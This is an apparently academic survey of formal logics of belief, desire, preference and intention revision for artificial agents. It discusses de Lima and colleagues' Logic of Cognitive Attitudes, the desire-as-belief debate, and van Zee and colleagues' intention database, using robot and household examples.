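Lorini and Rozplokhas acknowledge that adding up weights assumes that the members' opinions are independent and that everyone counts equally. If Ann and a fifth member read the same favourable review, the committee counts it twice. A single agent can also count evidence twice, by storing one sensor report as both *open* and *open* ∧ *open*. The semantics treats any two different formulas as separate evidence, so the designer has to decide which stored formulas are in fact separate.

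## Attraction, repulsion and preference in the same language

In their Logic of Cognitive Attitudes, de Lima and colleagues represent what an agent wants by keeping the same states and adding two atomic sentences for each agent. The sentence *good* means that the agent gets a reward or feels pleasure, and *bad* means that it gets a punishment or feels pain. A robot that stores *charging* → *good* in its base believes that charging brings a reward, and the semantics treats this belief as a desire to charge.

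### Desires in the belief base

For a single agent, the definitions are:

- The appetitive desire base contains every formula α for which the agent stores α → good.
- The aversive desire base contains every formula α for which the agent stores α → bad.
- A state is attractive to the agent if at least one formula in its appetitive desire base is true there.
- A state is repulsive to the agent if at least one formula in its aversive desire base is true there.

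A state can be both attractive and repulsive, since one fulfilled desire makes it attractive and one realized aversion makes it repulsive. As before, the agent considers a state possible if everything in its belief base is true there. The logic has the operators △ and □ for explicit and implicit belief, and four more for motivation:

- Att φ (complete attraction): every state of the context where φ is true is attractive.
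- Rep φ (complete repulsion): every state of the context where φ is true is repulsive.
- RAtt φ (realistic attraction): every state where φ is true and that the agent considers possible is attractive.
- RRep φ (realistic repulsion): every state where φ is true and that the agent considers possible is repulsive.

Suppose the robot stores *charging* → *full* and *full* → good. Its appetitive desire base contains *full* but not *charging*. If the context includes states where the robot is plugged in with a broken cable, the robot isn't completely attracted to charging, because those states aren't attractive. But it is realistically attracted to charging, because it considers those states impossible. Realistic attraction therefore extends to whatever the agent believes guarantees something it wants, including signs as well as means. If the robot believes that a green light on the dock is on only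 when the battery is full, it is realistically attracted to the green light.

Desires can also be about other agents. If the robot is agent 1 and the technician is agent 2, a robot that stores good₂ → good₁ wants the technician to be rewarded, and one that stores △₂*delivered* → good₁ wants the technician to believe that the parcel has arrived.

### A window instead of a box

The implicit belief operator is a box, so □φ requires every state that the agent considers possible to be one where φ is true. Att φ has the opposite requirement, that every state where φ is true be attractive. Logicians call an operator of this kind a window modality. Two principles follow directly:

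- Att φ → Att(φ ∧ ψ)
- Att(φ ∨ ψ) → (Att φ ∧ Att ψ)

If all the states where the robot charges are attractive, so are all the states where it charges and it's raining. And if all the states where it charges or delivers a parcel are attractive, then all the charging states and all the delivery states are attractive. Neither principle holds for belief, since a robot can believe that the door is open without believing that the door is open and the laboratory is staffed. *The Strength of Desires* (Dubois, Lorini and Prade, 2017) defends the same contrast, arguing that believing φ and believing ψ amounts to believing "φ and ψ", while desiring "φ or ψ" means desiring φ and desiring ψ.

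The window solves two problems that the box rule caused for desire. Under the box rule, a robot that desired a charged battery also desired to either have a charged battery or be at the foot of the stairs. With a window, it is attracted to this disjunction only if it is also attracted to being at the foot of the stairs. The box rule also made a robot with conflicting desires desire everything. With a window, a robot that stores *laboratory at noon* → good and *dock at noon* → good is attracted to each, but it doesn't follow that it is attracted to unrelated outcomes, such as the building burning down.

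Attraction to a proposition means only that every state where it holds contains something the robot wants, not that it wants the proposition on balance. A robot that is attracted to charging is therefore also attracted to charging while the building burns down. Attraction to both φ and ¬φ is more serious, because it makes every state attractive, so the robot is attracted to everything. *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, by Dubois, Lorini and Prade, uses a graded version of this approach and gives a set of desires a level of unacceptability, which corresponds to the level of inconsistency of a set of beliefs.

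The window also changes the side-effect problem, because it extends attraction from what the agent wants to whatever the agent believes guarantees it, whereas a box extends attraction to whatever follows from what the agent wants. Suppose the dental patient stores *filled* → good and *filled* → *pain*. She considers some states possible in which she is in pain without a filling, and these aren't attractive, so she isn't realistically attracted to pain. But if she also believes that only fillings hurt, she is realistically attracted to pain, because every painful state she considers possible includes a filling.

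### The less obvious axioms

| Axiom or rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | (Att φ ∧ Att(¬φ ∧ ψ)) → Att ψ | An agent attracted to φ, and to ψ without φ, is attracted to ψ |
| A4 | △(α → good) → Att α | An agent that stores "α brings a reward" is attracted to α |
| A5 | △(α → bad) → Rep α | An agent that stores "α brings a punishment" is repelled by α |
| A8 | □φ → RAtt ¬φ | An agent that believes φ is realistically attracted to ¬φ |
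| A9 | □φ → RRep ¬φ | An agent that believes φ is also realistically repelled by ¬φ |
| A10 | RAtt φ → □(φ → good) | An agent realistically attracted to φ believes that φ brings a reward |
| A11 | RRep φ → □(φ → bad) | An agent realistically repelled by φ believes that φ brings a punishment |
| R2 | From φ, infer Att ¬φ | Every agent is attracted to the negation of a theorem |

A2 and R2 hold for all four motivational operators. To see why A2 holds, suppose the robot is attracted both to charging and to delivering without charging. In any state where it delivers, it either charges as well or it doesn't. Both kinds of state are attractive, so it is attracted to delivering.

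Att φ is true exactly when φ is false in every unattractive state, so it is equivalent to applying a box over the unattractive states to ¬φ. A2 is axiom K for that box, and R2 is the rule that every theorem is true in all of those states.

A8 and A9 look much stranger. If the robot believes that the door is open, it considers no state possible where the door is shut. All such states are therefore both attractive and repulsive, just as every unicorn is both white and black if there are no unicorns. De Lima and colleagues explain that an agent that believes φ has no realistic concern about ¬φ. This convention is fine, but it means that RAtt φ indicates a desire for φ only if the robot also considers φ possible. If two conflicting sensor reports make the robot's base inconsistent, it is realistically attracted to everything and realistically repelled by everything, though its complete attractions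 and repulsions do not change.

A10 holds because any attractive and possible state makes some α true for which the agent stores α → good. The agent considers a state possible only if this stored formula is true there, so good is true there as well. The converse fails for a robot that stores only the formula good. This robot believes it will get a reward whatever happens, so it believes that charging brings a reward in the sense of A10. But its appetitive desire base is empty, and it isn't attracted to charging.

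De Lima and colleagues prove that the axioms are sound and complete for all models of the logic. The proof extends Lorini's method for belief by also adding *q* → good to the agent's base, where *q* is a new atomic sentence true at exactly the attractive worlds.

They also prove that none of the four operators is definable from the other operators in the language. For a robot with a finite base, RAtt φ is equivalent to Att(φ ∧ β), where β is the conjunction of everything the robot stores. This equivalence doesn't define RAtt, because β differs from robot to robot and a definition must use the same formula for all of them.

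Complete attraction isn't definable from realistic attraction either. Suppose the robot stores *charging* → good and *open*, and the door is shut in the only state in the context where *delivered* is true. The robot is completely attracted to *delivered* exactly when it is charging in that state. But it considers the state impossible because it stores *open*, so its realistic attitudes are the same whether or not it is charging there.

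### A robot that wants to charge

De Lima and colleagues combine attraction and repulsion into four positions. An agent is:

- motivated by φ if it is completely attracted to φ but not completely repelled by it;
- demotivated by φ if it is completely repelled by φ but not completely attracted to it;
- ambivalent about φ if it is both;
- indifferent about φ if it is neither.

The realistic versions use RAtt and RRep in place of Att and Rep.

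Let the robot store *charging* → good and *colliding* → bad, and let the context contain every combination of facts. For the robot's motivation, there are four kinds of state:

| State | Attractive? | Repulsive? |
|---|---|---|
| Charging, not colliding | Yes | No |
| Charging and colliding | Yes | Yes |
| Colliding, not charging | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

All the charging states are attractive, and some of them aren't repulsive, so charging motivates the robot. All the colliding states are repulsive, and some of them aren't attractive, so colliding demotivates it. It is ambivalent about doing both at once and indifferent about doing neither. The realistic positions are the same, because the robot considers at least one state of each kind possible.

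Now the robot learns that a trolley is parked against the dock, and it stores *charging* → *colliding*. States where it charges without colliding are no longer possible for it.

| Condition | Position before, complete and realistic | Realistic position after |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Motivated | Ambivalent |
| Colliding | Demotivated | Demotivated |
| Both | Ambivalent | Ambivalent |
| Neither | Indifferent | Indifferent |
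| Charging without colliding | Motivated | Ambivalent |

The change for charging is the desired one. Every charging state the robot still considers possible contains both a reward and a collision. The complete positions don't change, because they depend on the whole context. The robot still finds charging attractive in itself.

The last row is less satisfactory. The robot would like to charge without colliding, but it now considers this impossible, so by A8 and A9 it is realistically ambivalent about it. Realistic ambivalence therefore covers both conflicting reasons and a lack of any realistic concern. A designer can distinguish the two by also checking whether the robot believes the condition is false.

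Indifference is broad too, since here it means only that a condition guarantees neither a reward nor a punishment. Before the robot learns about the trolley, it counts as indifferent about "charging or colliding", because a collision without charging isn't attractive and charging without a collision isn't repulsive. Yet every state where this disjunction is true contains something that matters to the robot.

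### A preference with three levels

De Lima and colleagues define preference from these positions. An agent prefers φ to ψ if it is motivated by φ but not by ψ, or demotivated by ψ but not by φ. They prove that this relation is a strict partial order, which means that an agent never prefers φ to itself, that if it prefers φ to ψ it does not prefer ψ to φ, and that if it prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ, it prefers φ to χ.

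The definition yields a much simpler order than this suggests, because it places every condition on one of three levels:

1. Conditions that motivate the agent.
2. Conditions about which it is ambivalent or indifferent.
3. Conditions that demotivate it.

The agent prefers anything on a higher level to anything on a lower one and has no preference within a level. Before the robot learns about the trolley, it prefers charging to doing neither, and doing neither to colliding. Afterwards, charging and doing neither are both on the middle level of its realistic preferences, so it has no realistic preference between charging with a collision and standing still.

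That is reasonable if the reward and the damage are about equal. But the result would be the same if the collision would wreck the robot, or if it would be a slight bump and the battery were almost empty, because the order ignores the strength of reasons. It also ignores their number. A robot that also stores *delivered* → good doesn't prefer charging and delivering to charging alone, since both are on the top level.

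De Lima and colleagues plan two refinements. One is strong motivation, which requires every state where φ is true to be attractive and not repulsive. Ordinary motivation requires only one non-repulsive state, so even before the robot learns about the trolley, charging motivates it but doesn't strongly motivate it. The other refinement gives motivation and demotivation numerical strengths. An agent would then prefer φ to ψ if φ motivates it more than ψ does, or if ψ demotivates it more than φ does.

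This graded definition could make an agent prefer each of two options to the other. Suppose charging with a collision motivates and demotivates the robot with strength 5 each, while a short detour does both with strength 1. The robot would prefer the collision because it motivates more, and also prefer the detour because it demotivates less. To avoid this, the logic must either forbid anything from both motivating and demotivating the agent or combine the two strengths into one. The first option would exclude the cases that need weighing.

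### Ordering worlds by plausibility and desirability

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) presents an earlier theory that allows any number of levels. Each agent has two orderings of the worlds it can't rule out, one by plausibility and one by desirability. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. It desires φ if φ is false in all the least desirable worlds. It strongly desires φ if every world where φ is true is more desirable than every world where φ is false.

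Suppose the robot ranks the four kinds of state in this order, from best to worst: charging without colliding, neither charging nor colliding, charging and colliding, colliding without charging. The robot desires anything that excludes the worst state, so it desires to charge, to stand still, and even to charge and collide. In the belief-base logic, however, it is indifferent about standing still.

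The same is true of Lorini's own example, in which two vehicles meet at a crossroads and each strongly desires to avoid a collision and not to lose time. It follows that each vehicle desires to be the only one that loses time, because that is better than a collision. An ordering represents how much better one world is than another only by their places in the ranking. It also has no neutral point between good and bad, whereas the belief-base logic has one but doesn't rank worlds within the good or the bad.

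Strong desire avoids some of these results, since neither vehicle strongly desires to lose time alone, but it is very demanding. Suppose the robot strongly desires both to charge and to avoid collisions, and can't rule out charging with a collision or neither charging nor colliding. The first desire requires charging with a collision to be better than doing neither, and the second requires the opposite. Two strong desires are compatible only if, among the worlds that the agent can't rule out, fulfilling one of them always fulfils the other. This condition holds at the crossroads because a collision always costs time, so a vehicle that loses no time has also avoided a collision.

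The ordering handles preference much better. An optimistic agent compares the best worlds where φ is true to the best worlds where ψ is true, while a pessimistic agent compares the worst. For realistic preference, the agent considers only its most plausible worlds. If these are the three kinds that remain once the robot knows about the trolley, an optimistic robot compares charging and colliding to standing still, and prefers not to charge. A pessimistic robot compares charging and colliding to colliding without charging, and prefers to charge. In the belief-base logic, neither robot had a preference.

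Lorini also defines conditional desire. An agent desires φ conditional on ψ if φ is false in all the least desirable worlds among those where ψ is false. The idea is that if the agent started to desire ψ, the worlds where ψ is true would no longer be among the least desirable, so the least desirable of the remaining worlds would take their place. If the robot started to desire collisions, its least desirable worlds would be ones where it stands still. It would still desire to charge but would no longer desire to stand still.

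This isn't what people usually mean by a conditional desire. Someone who wants an umbrella if it rains doesn't mean that they would want one if they started to want rain. The belief-base logic has no operator for conditional desire, but it can represent the umbrella example if the designer chooses the right formula. Storing (*rain* ∧ *umbrella*) → good would make the agent prefer a wet day with an umbrella to a dry day. Storing (*rain* ∧ ¬*umbrella*) → bad instead makes the agent averse to being without an umbrella in the rain, and indifferent between a wet day with one and a dry day.

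Lorini keeps the two orderings independent because he is modelling ideal agents that don't engage in wishful thinking. A designer can choose any pair of orderings, and the theory has no rule for finding them in a program's memory. In the belief-base logic, the program's memory determines what is attractive, but only because the logic treats some beliefs as desires.

### Whether desires reduce to beliefs

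According to a view that goes back to David Hume, beliefs and desires are different kinds of state, and no belief about what is good amounts to wanting it. The opposing desire-as-belief thesis is that to desire something is to believe it is good. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their semantics is in line with this anti-Humean view. They say they could have taken the desire bases as primitive but chose to define everything from one kind of base for minimality.

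David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that the desire-as-belief thesis leads to a contradiction. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate his argument with probabilities. Let p° be the proposition that p is desirable. The argument has these steps:

1. By the thesis, the strength of an agent's desire for p equals the probability it gives to p°.
2. Learning that p is true shouldn't change how much the agent desires p. This is the invariance requirement.
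3. So learning p can't change the probability of p°, which means that p and p° must be independent.
4. But an agent can learn something that makes them dependent.

For example, suppose the robot gives probability ½ to the proposition that it will charge and ½ to the proposition that charging is desirable, and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations has probability ¼. It then learns that the two propositions aren't both true. The remaining three combinations now have probability ⅓ each, so the probability that charging is desirable is ⅓. If it next learns that it will charge, this probability falls to 0. By the thesis, its desire to charge also falls from ⅓ to 0, which violates invariance.

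Bradley and List reply by dividing each possible world into a non-evaluative part, such as the physical facts, and an evaluative part, such as the facts about what is good. If the agent treats these parts as independent, learning a purely non-evaluative fact doesn't change its beliefs about what is good. The thesis and the invariance requirement are then compatible for non-evaluative propositions whose desirability is a purely evaluative matter. Lewis's argument works only if the agent learns something that mixes the two parts, such as "I won't charge, or charging isn't desirable". They argue that after learning this, the agent has no reason to keep its desire fixed when it discovers that it will charge.

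They support this with the example of a decathlete who is a poor sprinter but a good high jumper, and so prefers a scoring system that favours jumping. If the athlete learns that they will sprint well, they might prefer one that favours sprinting. The athlete's evaluations depend on what they expect to happen, so it isn't surprising that new information changes them. The reply is convincing, but a Humean could still reject the thesis on other grounds.

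Others have tried to change the thesis instead. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, avoid Lewis's result by allowing the goodness of a proposition to depend partly on the agent's state of mind. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that the strength of a desire equals the expected goodness of its object, and shows that this is consistent with decision theory. However, *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version with many levels of goodness, assuming that the contents of propositions about value aren't fixed.

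De Lima and colleagues leave it to future work to find conditions like Bradley and List's for their logic, but the simplest case follows from their definitions. Suppose the robot plugs itself in and adds *charging* to its base. This formula doesn't have the form α → good or α → bad, so the same states remain attractive and repulsive, and complete attraction to charging doesn't change. Realistic attraction doesn't change either, because the new belief only excludes states where the robot isn't charging. So invariance holds for every stored formula that isn't itself a desire or an aversion.

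Lewis's problem returns if the robot has to keep its beliefs consistent. Suppose it stores *charging* → good and then learns *charging* → ¬good, which is equivalent to "I won't charge, or I won't get a reward". These two beliefs are consistent as long as it doesn't charge. If it then learns that it is charging, it must give up at least one of them. Under the revision rule that de Lima and colleagues describe in an appendix, the robot keeps only what belongs to every largest consistent selection that includes the new information. One selection keeps *charging* → good and the other keeps *charging* → ¬good, so learning that it is charging makes the robot drop both beliefs and stop wanting to charge.

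Avoiding probabilities therefore isn't enough to escape the objection. *Desire Expectation Invariance*, by Bradley and Stefánsson, notes that John Collins showed in 1988 that a qualitative version of the thesis conflicts with plausible constraints on belief revision. But Bradley and List's reply still applies, because what the robot learned combined a fact about its charging with one about its reward.

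A Humean can also keep most of the logic by treating the desire bases as primitive. The attractive and repulsive states and all four operators would keep their definitions. Only the axioms that tie motivation to beliefs about good and bad (A4, A5, A10 and A11) would have to be dropped. A person could then believe that exercise brings pleasure without being attracted to it. For a robot whose program stores its targets in a separate list, primitive desire bases are the more accurate description.

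### No operator for intention or time

The Logic of Cognitive Attitudes has no operators for intention or time. A robot that stores *laboratory at noon* → good and *dock at noon* → good is motivated by both and prefers neither. Once it decides on the laboratory, it will behave differently, but the logic can't express what has changed. The designer could add an atomic sentence for "the robot has chosen the laboratory", but no axiom would connect it to the robot's attractions or its actions.

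Attraction also doesn't end when the agent gets what it wants. A robot that is already charging is still attracted to charging, whereas in Cohen and Levesque's logic an agent has an achievement goal only if it believes the goal hasn't been achieved yet. A designer can put a time into the name of an atomic sentence, as in *laboratory at noon*, but without temporal operators the language can't express the difference between wanting to be charged eventually and wanting to stay charged, or any of Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies.

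## How beliefs, desires and intentions change

The Logic of Cognitive Attitudes has no operators for time, but de Lima and colleagues extend it with operators for changing what an agent stores. There are two basic operations:

- +ᵢα (private belief expansion) adds the formula α to agent i's belief base.
- −ᵢα (private forgetting) removes α from agent i's belief base.

*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* already included the first operation. Both operations are private because they change neither the facts nor the other agents' belief bases. So if the technician tells the robot that the lift has broken down, the designer needs a second operation to make the technician believe that the robot has heard.

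The basic operations combine into programs through sequences, choices and tests, as actions do in KARO. As before, [π]φ means that φ holds after every way of running the program π, and ⟨π⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one.

Forgetting removes only the stored formula. If the robot stores *open*, *open* → *staffed* and *staffed*, and then forgets *staffed*, it still implicitly believes *staffed* because this follows from the other two. Forgetting is therefore weaker than contraction in belief revision, after which the agent no longer believes the formula, even implicitly.

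### Bob's untidy room

In de Lima and colleagues' example, a mother finds her son Bob's room in a mess and wants to motivate him to tidy it. Bob stores four formulas:

- *tidy* → *tired*
- *tired* → bad
- *crepes* → good
- ¬*tv* → bad

He believes that tidying will tire him, he dislikes being tired or missing television, and he likes crepes. His mother can make three remarks.

| Remark | Content | Operation |
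|---|---|---|
| Threat | He can't watch television this afternoon if he doesn't tidy | Add ¬*tidy* → ¬*tv* |
| Promise | He gets crepes if he tidies | Add *tidy* → *crepes* |
| Reassurance | Tidying takes a few minutes and won't necessarily tire him | Remove *tidy* → *tired* |

Before she speaks, Bob is tired in every state he considers possible where he tidies, so all these states are repulsive. Some contain no crepes, so they aren't all attractive, and tidying realistically demotivates him. Not tidying guarantees neither a reward nor a punishment, so he is realistically indifferent about it. He therefore realistically prefers not to tidy. The same calculation gives his realistic attitudes after each combination of remarks.

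| Remarks | Tidying | Not tidying | Bob realistically prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Demotivated | Indifferent | Not tidying |
| Threat | Demotivated | Demotivated | Neither |
| Promise | Ambivalent | Indifferent | Neither |
| Reassurance | Indifferent | Indifferent | Neither |
| Threat and promise | Ambivalent | Demotivated | Tidying |
| Threat and reassurance | Indifferent | Demotivated | Tidying |
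| Promise and reassurance | Motivated | Indifferent | Tidying |
| All three | Motivated | Demotivated | Tidying |

Preference in this logic has only three levels, with indifference and ambivalence both in the middle. Bob initially ranks tidying one level below not tidying. The threat lowers not tidying by one level, and the promise and the reassurance each raise tidying by one level. Any one of these remarks therefore removes his preference against tidying, and any two reverse it.

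Bob's mother can't motivate him to tidy just by adding formulas. An addition never gives him more possible states and never stops a state from being attractive or repulsive, so whatever realistically repelled him before still does. The promise alone therefore makes him ambivalent, and he is motivated only in the cases where he has also forgotten that tidying is tiring.

None of the remarks changes what Bob finds good or bad in itself. He remains completely indifferent about both tidying and not tidying, because the context always includes states where he tidies without getting tired and states where he watches television in an untidy room. To change a desire or an aversion, his mother would have to add something like *tidy* → good or make him forget *tired* → bad. The model assumes that Bob believes whatever she tells him.

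### The vocabulary has to include the remarks

The formal version of the example needs a correction. De Lima and colleagues claim that [π](Bob realistically prefers tidying) is true, where π is the program of making any two different remarks. They evaluate this formula in the context generated by Bob's vocabulary, the set of formulas he could store. In both the conference and extended versions of the paper, this vocabulary consists of his four initial formulas.

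No state in that context has a base containing the threat or the promise, so adding either one leads to no state. Every pair of remarks includes at least one addition, and [π]φ is true for any φ if π can't run. The claim is therefore vacuously true, but so is the claim that after any two remarks Bob still prefers not to tidy.

Adding the threat and the promise to the vocabulary solves this. The context grows from 1,024 states to 4,096, and the results in the table hold. A designer can catch mistakes of this kind by also checking ⟨π⟩⊤, which is false if π can't run.

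### Revising beliefs that conflict

Adding a formula can make a base inconsistent. Suppose the robot stores *open*, *open* → *staffed* and *lift*, and then learns that nobody is in the laboratory. If it simply adds ¬*staffed*, no state makes all four formulas true, so the robot implicitly believes every formula.

Revision avoids this by removing some formulas as well as adding one. De Lima and colleagues' rule considers every consistent selection that includes the new formula and that can't take in another stored formula without becoming inconsistent. Here there are two:

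- ¬*staffed*, *lift* and *open*
- ¬*staffed*, *lift* and *open* → *staffed*

The robot keeps only the formulas that all the selections share, ¬*staffed* and *lift*. It gives up both *open* and the rule because nothing in its base favours one over the other. In the appendix that defines this revision method, the formal definition requires each selection to include the new formula, but the prose omits this requirement. Without it, the three original formulas would also be a selection, and the robot would lose the information it had just received.

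*Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2021) lets a designer protect some formulas by dividing each belief base into a core, which revision does not change, and a mutable part. If *open* → *staffed* is in the core, the robot keeps it and gives up *open*.

A core could also protect desires, but this can lead to false beliefs. Suppose the robot stores *charging* and *charging* → good, then learns ¬good because it hasn't received a reward. Without a core, it gives up both formulas, so a single missing reward makes it lose its desire to charge. With the desire in the core, it concludes that it isn't charging, even if the cable is plugged in. Both problems arise because *charging* → good represents both a desire and a prediction without exceptions.

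The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated it in 1991 as six postulates. In these, ψ is a formula that sums up everything the agent believes, and ψ ∘ φ is the result of revising it by φ. Four of the postulates matter here:

- R1: ψ ∘ φ implies φ.
- R2: If φ is consistent with ψ, then ψ ∘ φ is equivalent to ψ ∧ φ.
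- R3: If φ is consistent, so is ψ ∘ φ.
- R4: Revising equivalent beliefs by equivalent formulas has equivalent results.

The rule for belief bases satisfies the first three whenever the new formula is consistent, but it does not satisfy R4. Suppose the robot stores *open* ∧ *lift* as one formula instead of two. Its beliefs have the same consequences as before, but when it learns ¬*staffed*, it loses *lift* along with *open*. This is defensible if the two facts came in a single message, since an error in one part casts doubt on the other, but it is a mistake if the programmer just happened to write them on one line.

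R3 also needs rewording when there are several agents. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) represents all the agents' beliefs in one model, and points out that the formulas true in a model are always consistent, even if an agent in it believes a contradiction. The same is true of a state made of belief bases. R3 must therefore require each agent's own beliefs to be consistent.

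### A database of dated intentions

The belief-base logic does not represent intentions, so none of these operations affects them. In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating intention revision as a database problem. A planner decides what to do, while a database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent with one another. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham followed this in 2010 with a paper on revising beliefs and intentions jointly. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), by van Zee, Doder, Icard, Pacuit and colleagues, presents a more developed version.

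Van Zee and colleagues give the example of Bobby, a household robot that goes through three versions of its software. The first drops its current task whenever someone gives it a new one. The second leaves every task until just before the deadline and arrives after the shop has closed. The third keeps a schedule but can't rearrange it, so when it has to clean at midday, it misses its two o'clock shopping trip and nobody gets dinner. They conclude that a theory of commitment has to cover when an agent will act as well as what it will achieve.

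An intention in their logic is a pair (a, t), which means doing the action a at time t, and the database holds at most one action for each time. The agent has two kinds of belief:

- Strong beliefs are about what is possible or inevitable, whatever the agent goes on to do.
- Weak beliefs are everything that follows from the strong beliefs together with the assumption that the agent will do what it intends.

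If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, it weakly believes that it will have food at time 1, so it can plan to cook then. Bobby can intend to buy food without believing that it has enough money, as long as it doesn't believe that it has too little. The requirement is this weak because people often commit to something before working out how to make it possible.

Let pre(a, b)₀ mean that the precondition for doing a at time 0 and b at time 1 is met, and let ◇₀ mean "on at least one path from time 0". If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, the coherence condition is:

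◇₀ (pre(*food*, x, *equip*)₀ for some action x)

The database is coherent as long as Bobby's strong beliefs don't rule this out. The precondition applies to the whole sequence because Bobby might have enough money for either purchase but not for both.

Van Zee and colleagues prove that a coherent database has consistent weak beliefs. They are right that the converse is false, but their example doesn't show it. In the example, Bobby intends to buy food and then equipment, although its strong beliefs rule out doing both, so its weak beliefs are contradictory. A better example is a robot that believes it might do both but also believes that the joint precondition isn't met. These beliefs are consistent because preconditions in this logic are sufficient, but not necessary, for an action to be possible.

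### Postulates for revising intentions

An input to the database consists of a new strong belief φ and a new intention i, either of which may be empty. The database first revises its strong beliefs by the AGM postulates, ignoring its intentions, which excludes the wishful thinking of Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent. If ψ now stands for the revised beliefs and I for the old intentions, the new intentions I′ have to satisfy five more postulates:

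- P1: I′ is coherent with ψ.
- P2: If i by itself is coherent with ψ, then i is in I′.
- P3: If I and i together are coherent with ψ, then I′ contains all of them.
- P4: I′ contains nothing except i and members of I.
- P5: No larger set that contains I′ and satisfies P4 is coherent with ψ.

P3 follows from P4 and P5, so it is there only for clarity.

Suppose that a patient can spend the morning at the dentist or at work, and the afternoon eating out or at the cinema. She intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. She now learns that she can't eat after seeing the dentist, and at the same time decides to go to the cinema in the afternoon. The revision has four steps:

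1. She revises her strong beliefs, so no path has a meal after the dentist.
2. Going to the cinema is coherent with these beliefs, so by P2 she intends it.
3. She can intend only one action for the afternoon, so she drops the meal.
4. Going to the dentist and then the cinema is coherent, so by P5 she keeps the dentist.

Van Zee and colleagues use this example to show that revising by a belief and an intention together can differ from revising by one and then the other. If the patient learns about the meal before deciding on the cinema, she has to drop either the meal or the dentist. If she drops the dentist and then decides on the cinema, the cinema replaces the meal and she has no plans for the morning.

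Dropping the meal first would not always be right either. Suppose her new intention had been to spend the morning at work. Revising by both together, she would keep the meal and intend to eat out after work. So whichever intention she drops first, some later decision would make that the wrong choice.

### Where the postulates go wrong

Under P2, a new intention removes any conflicting intentions from the database, which reverses Bratman's filter on options. If the planner forwarded every request to the database, the database would behave like Bobby's first version. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the planner has already decided to adopt the new intention, so the filter has to be in the planner, which their logic doesn't describe. Under P4, the database also can't move a shopping trip from two o'clock to four, so the planner has to reschedule it.

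A different problem is that P5 can make an agent keep an intention that no longer serves a purpose. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cook it, and learns that the stove is broken. Cooking is no longer coherent with Bobby's beliefs, so Bobby drops the intention to cook. Buying the food is still possible, so P5 requires Bobby to keep the intention to buy it, although Bobby has no use for the ingredients. The database is a set of dated actions and doesn't record which action serves which purpose.

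Van Zee and colleagues themselves discuss a more dramatic case. Bobby can't afford both the food and the equipment, but it could rob a bank between the two purchases, which makes the two intentions coherent. If robbery is the only way to do both, Bobby now weakly believes that it will rob a bank, although it never intended to. Their remedy is to add the strong belief that no path contains a robbery, or to remove robbery from the list of actions. Either works, but both represent Bobby's unwillingness to rob the bank as an inability, because the database stores no aversions.

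### The representation theorem and repeated revision

The main theorem characterizes every method of revision that satisfies the postulates. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) notes that some earlier AGM-like proposals for intention had postulates but no such theorem. For each ψ there must be a ranking ≤ψ of the models by plausibility, and for each set of intentions I a selection function γ. If ψ′ stands for the revised beliefs, the results of revision are:

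- Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ)
- I′ = γ(Mod(ψ′), i)

Mod(φ) is the set of models where φ is true. The first line means the agent's new beliefs hold in exactly the most plausible models that fit the new information. The theorem covers revision only up to a fixed time, because a single formula can't generally describe beliefs about an infinite future.

This is informative for beliefs because it turns a list of postulates into a single ranking. It adds little for intentions, since the conditions on the selection function just restate the five postulates. When several sets of intentions satisfy them, as with the patient who has to drop either the dentist or the meal, the postulates don't determine which set the agent should keep.

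The AGM postulates also constrain repeated revision too weakly, since they don't relate the ranking after a revision to the one before. Van Zee and colleagues therefore add postulates from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, and give a method that satisfies them. The method assigns each model a number, with 0 for the most plausible. When the agent learns φ, the numbers of the models where φ is true all fall by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0, and the numbers of the other models rise by 1.

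Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, and learns that it can't do both.

| What Bobby can buy | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

Bobby now believes that it can buy either one. The method takes the new intention first, if there is one, and then adds the old intentions, earliest first, as long as the set stays coherent. Bobby keeps the food and drops the equipment. This rule gives a definite answer, but it would keep a trivial errand at nine over an important appointment at ten.

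Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of belief change, that AGM theory requires preference structures such as a plausibility ranking but offers little guidance on how to obtain them from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The database view thus grounds intentions better than beliefs, because a program can easily store a list of dated actions but is much less likely to store a plausibility ranking of all possible futures.

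### Suspending, dropping and repairing intentions

BDI software usually revises intentions with rules in the program. In Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, an intention is a stack of partly completed plans, with the plan for the main goal at the bottom and the plans for its subgoals above it. Over a goal's life-cycle, a BDI agent adopts the goal, pursues it by running a plan, may suspend and resume it, and finally achieves or drops it.

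| Change | What the program can do | What happens in the database of dated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending | The robot stops delivering while it charges, but keeps its half-finished plan | The remaining actions disappear, and nothing records that they should return |
| Dropping | The robot removes the plan for the main goal together with the plans for its subgoals | Only the actions that are no longer coherent disappear |
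| Repairing | When the main corridor is blocked, the robot picks another plan for the same goal | The blocked action disappears, and the planner has to supply another |

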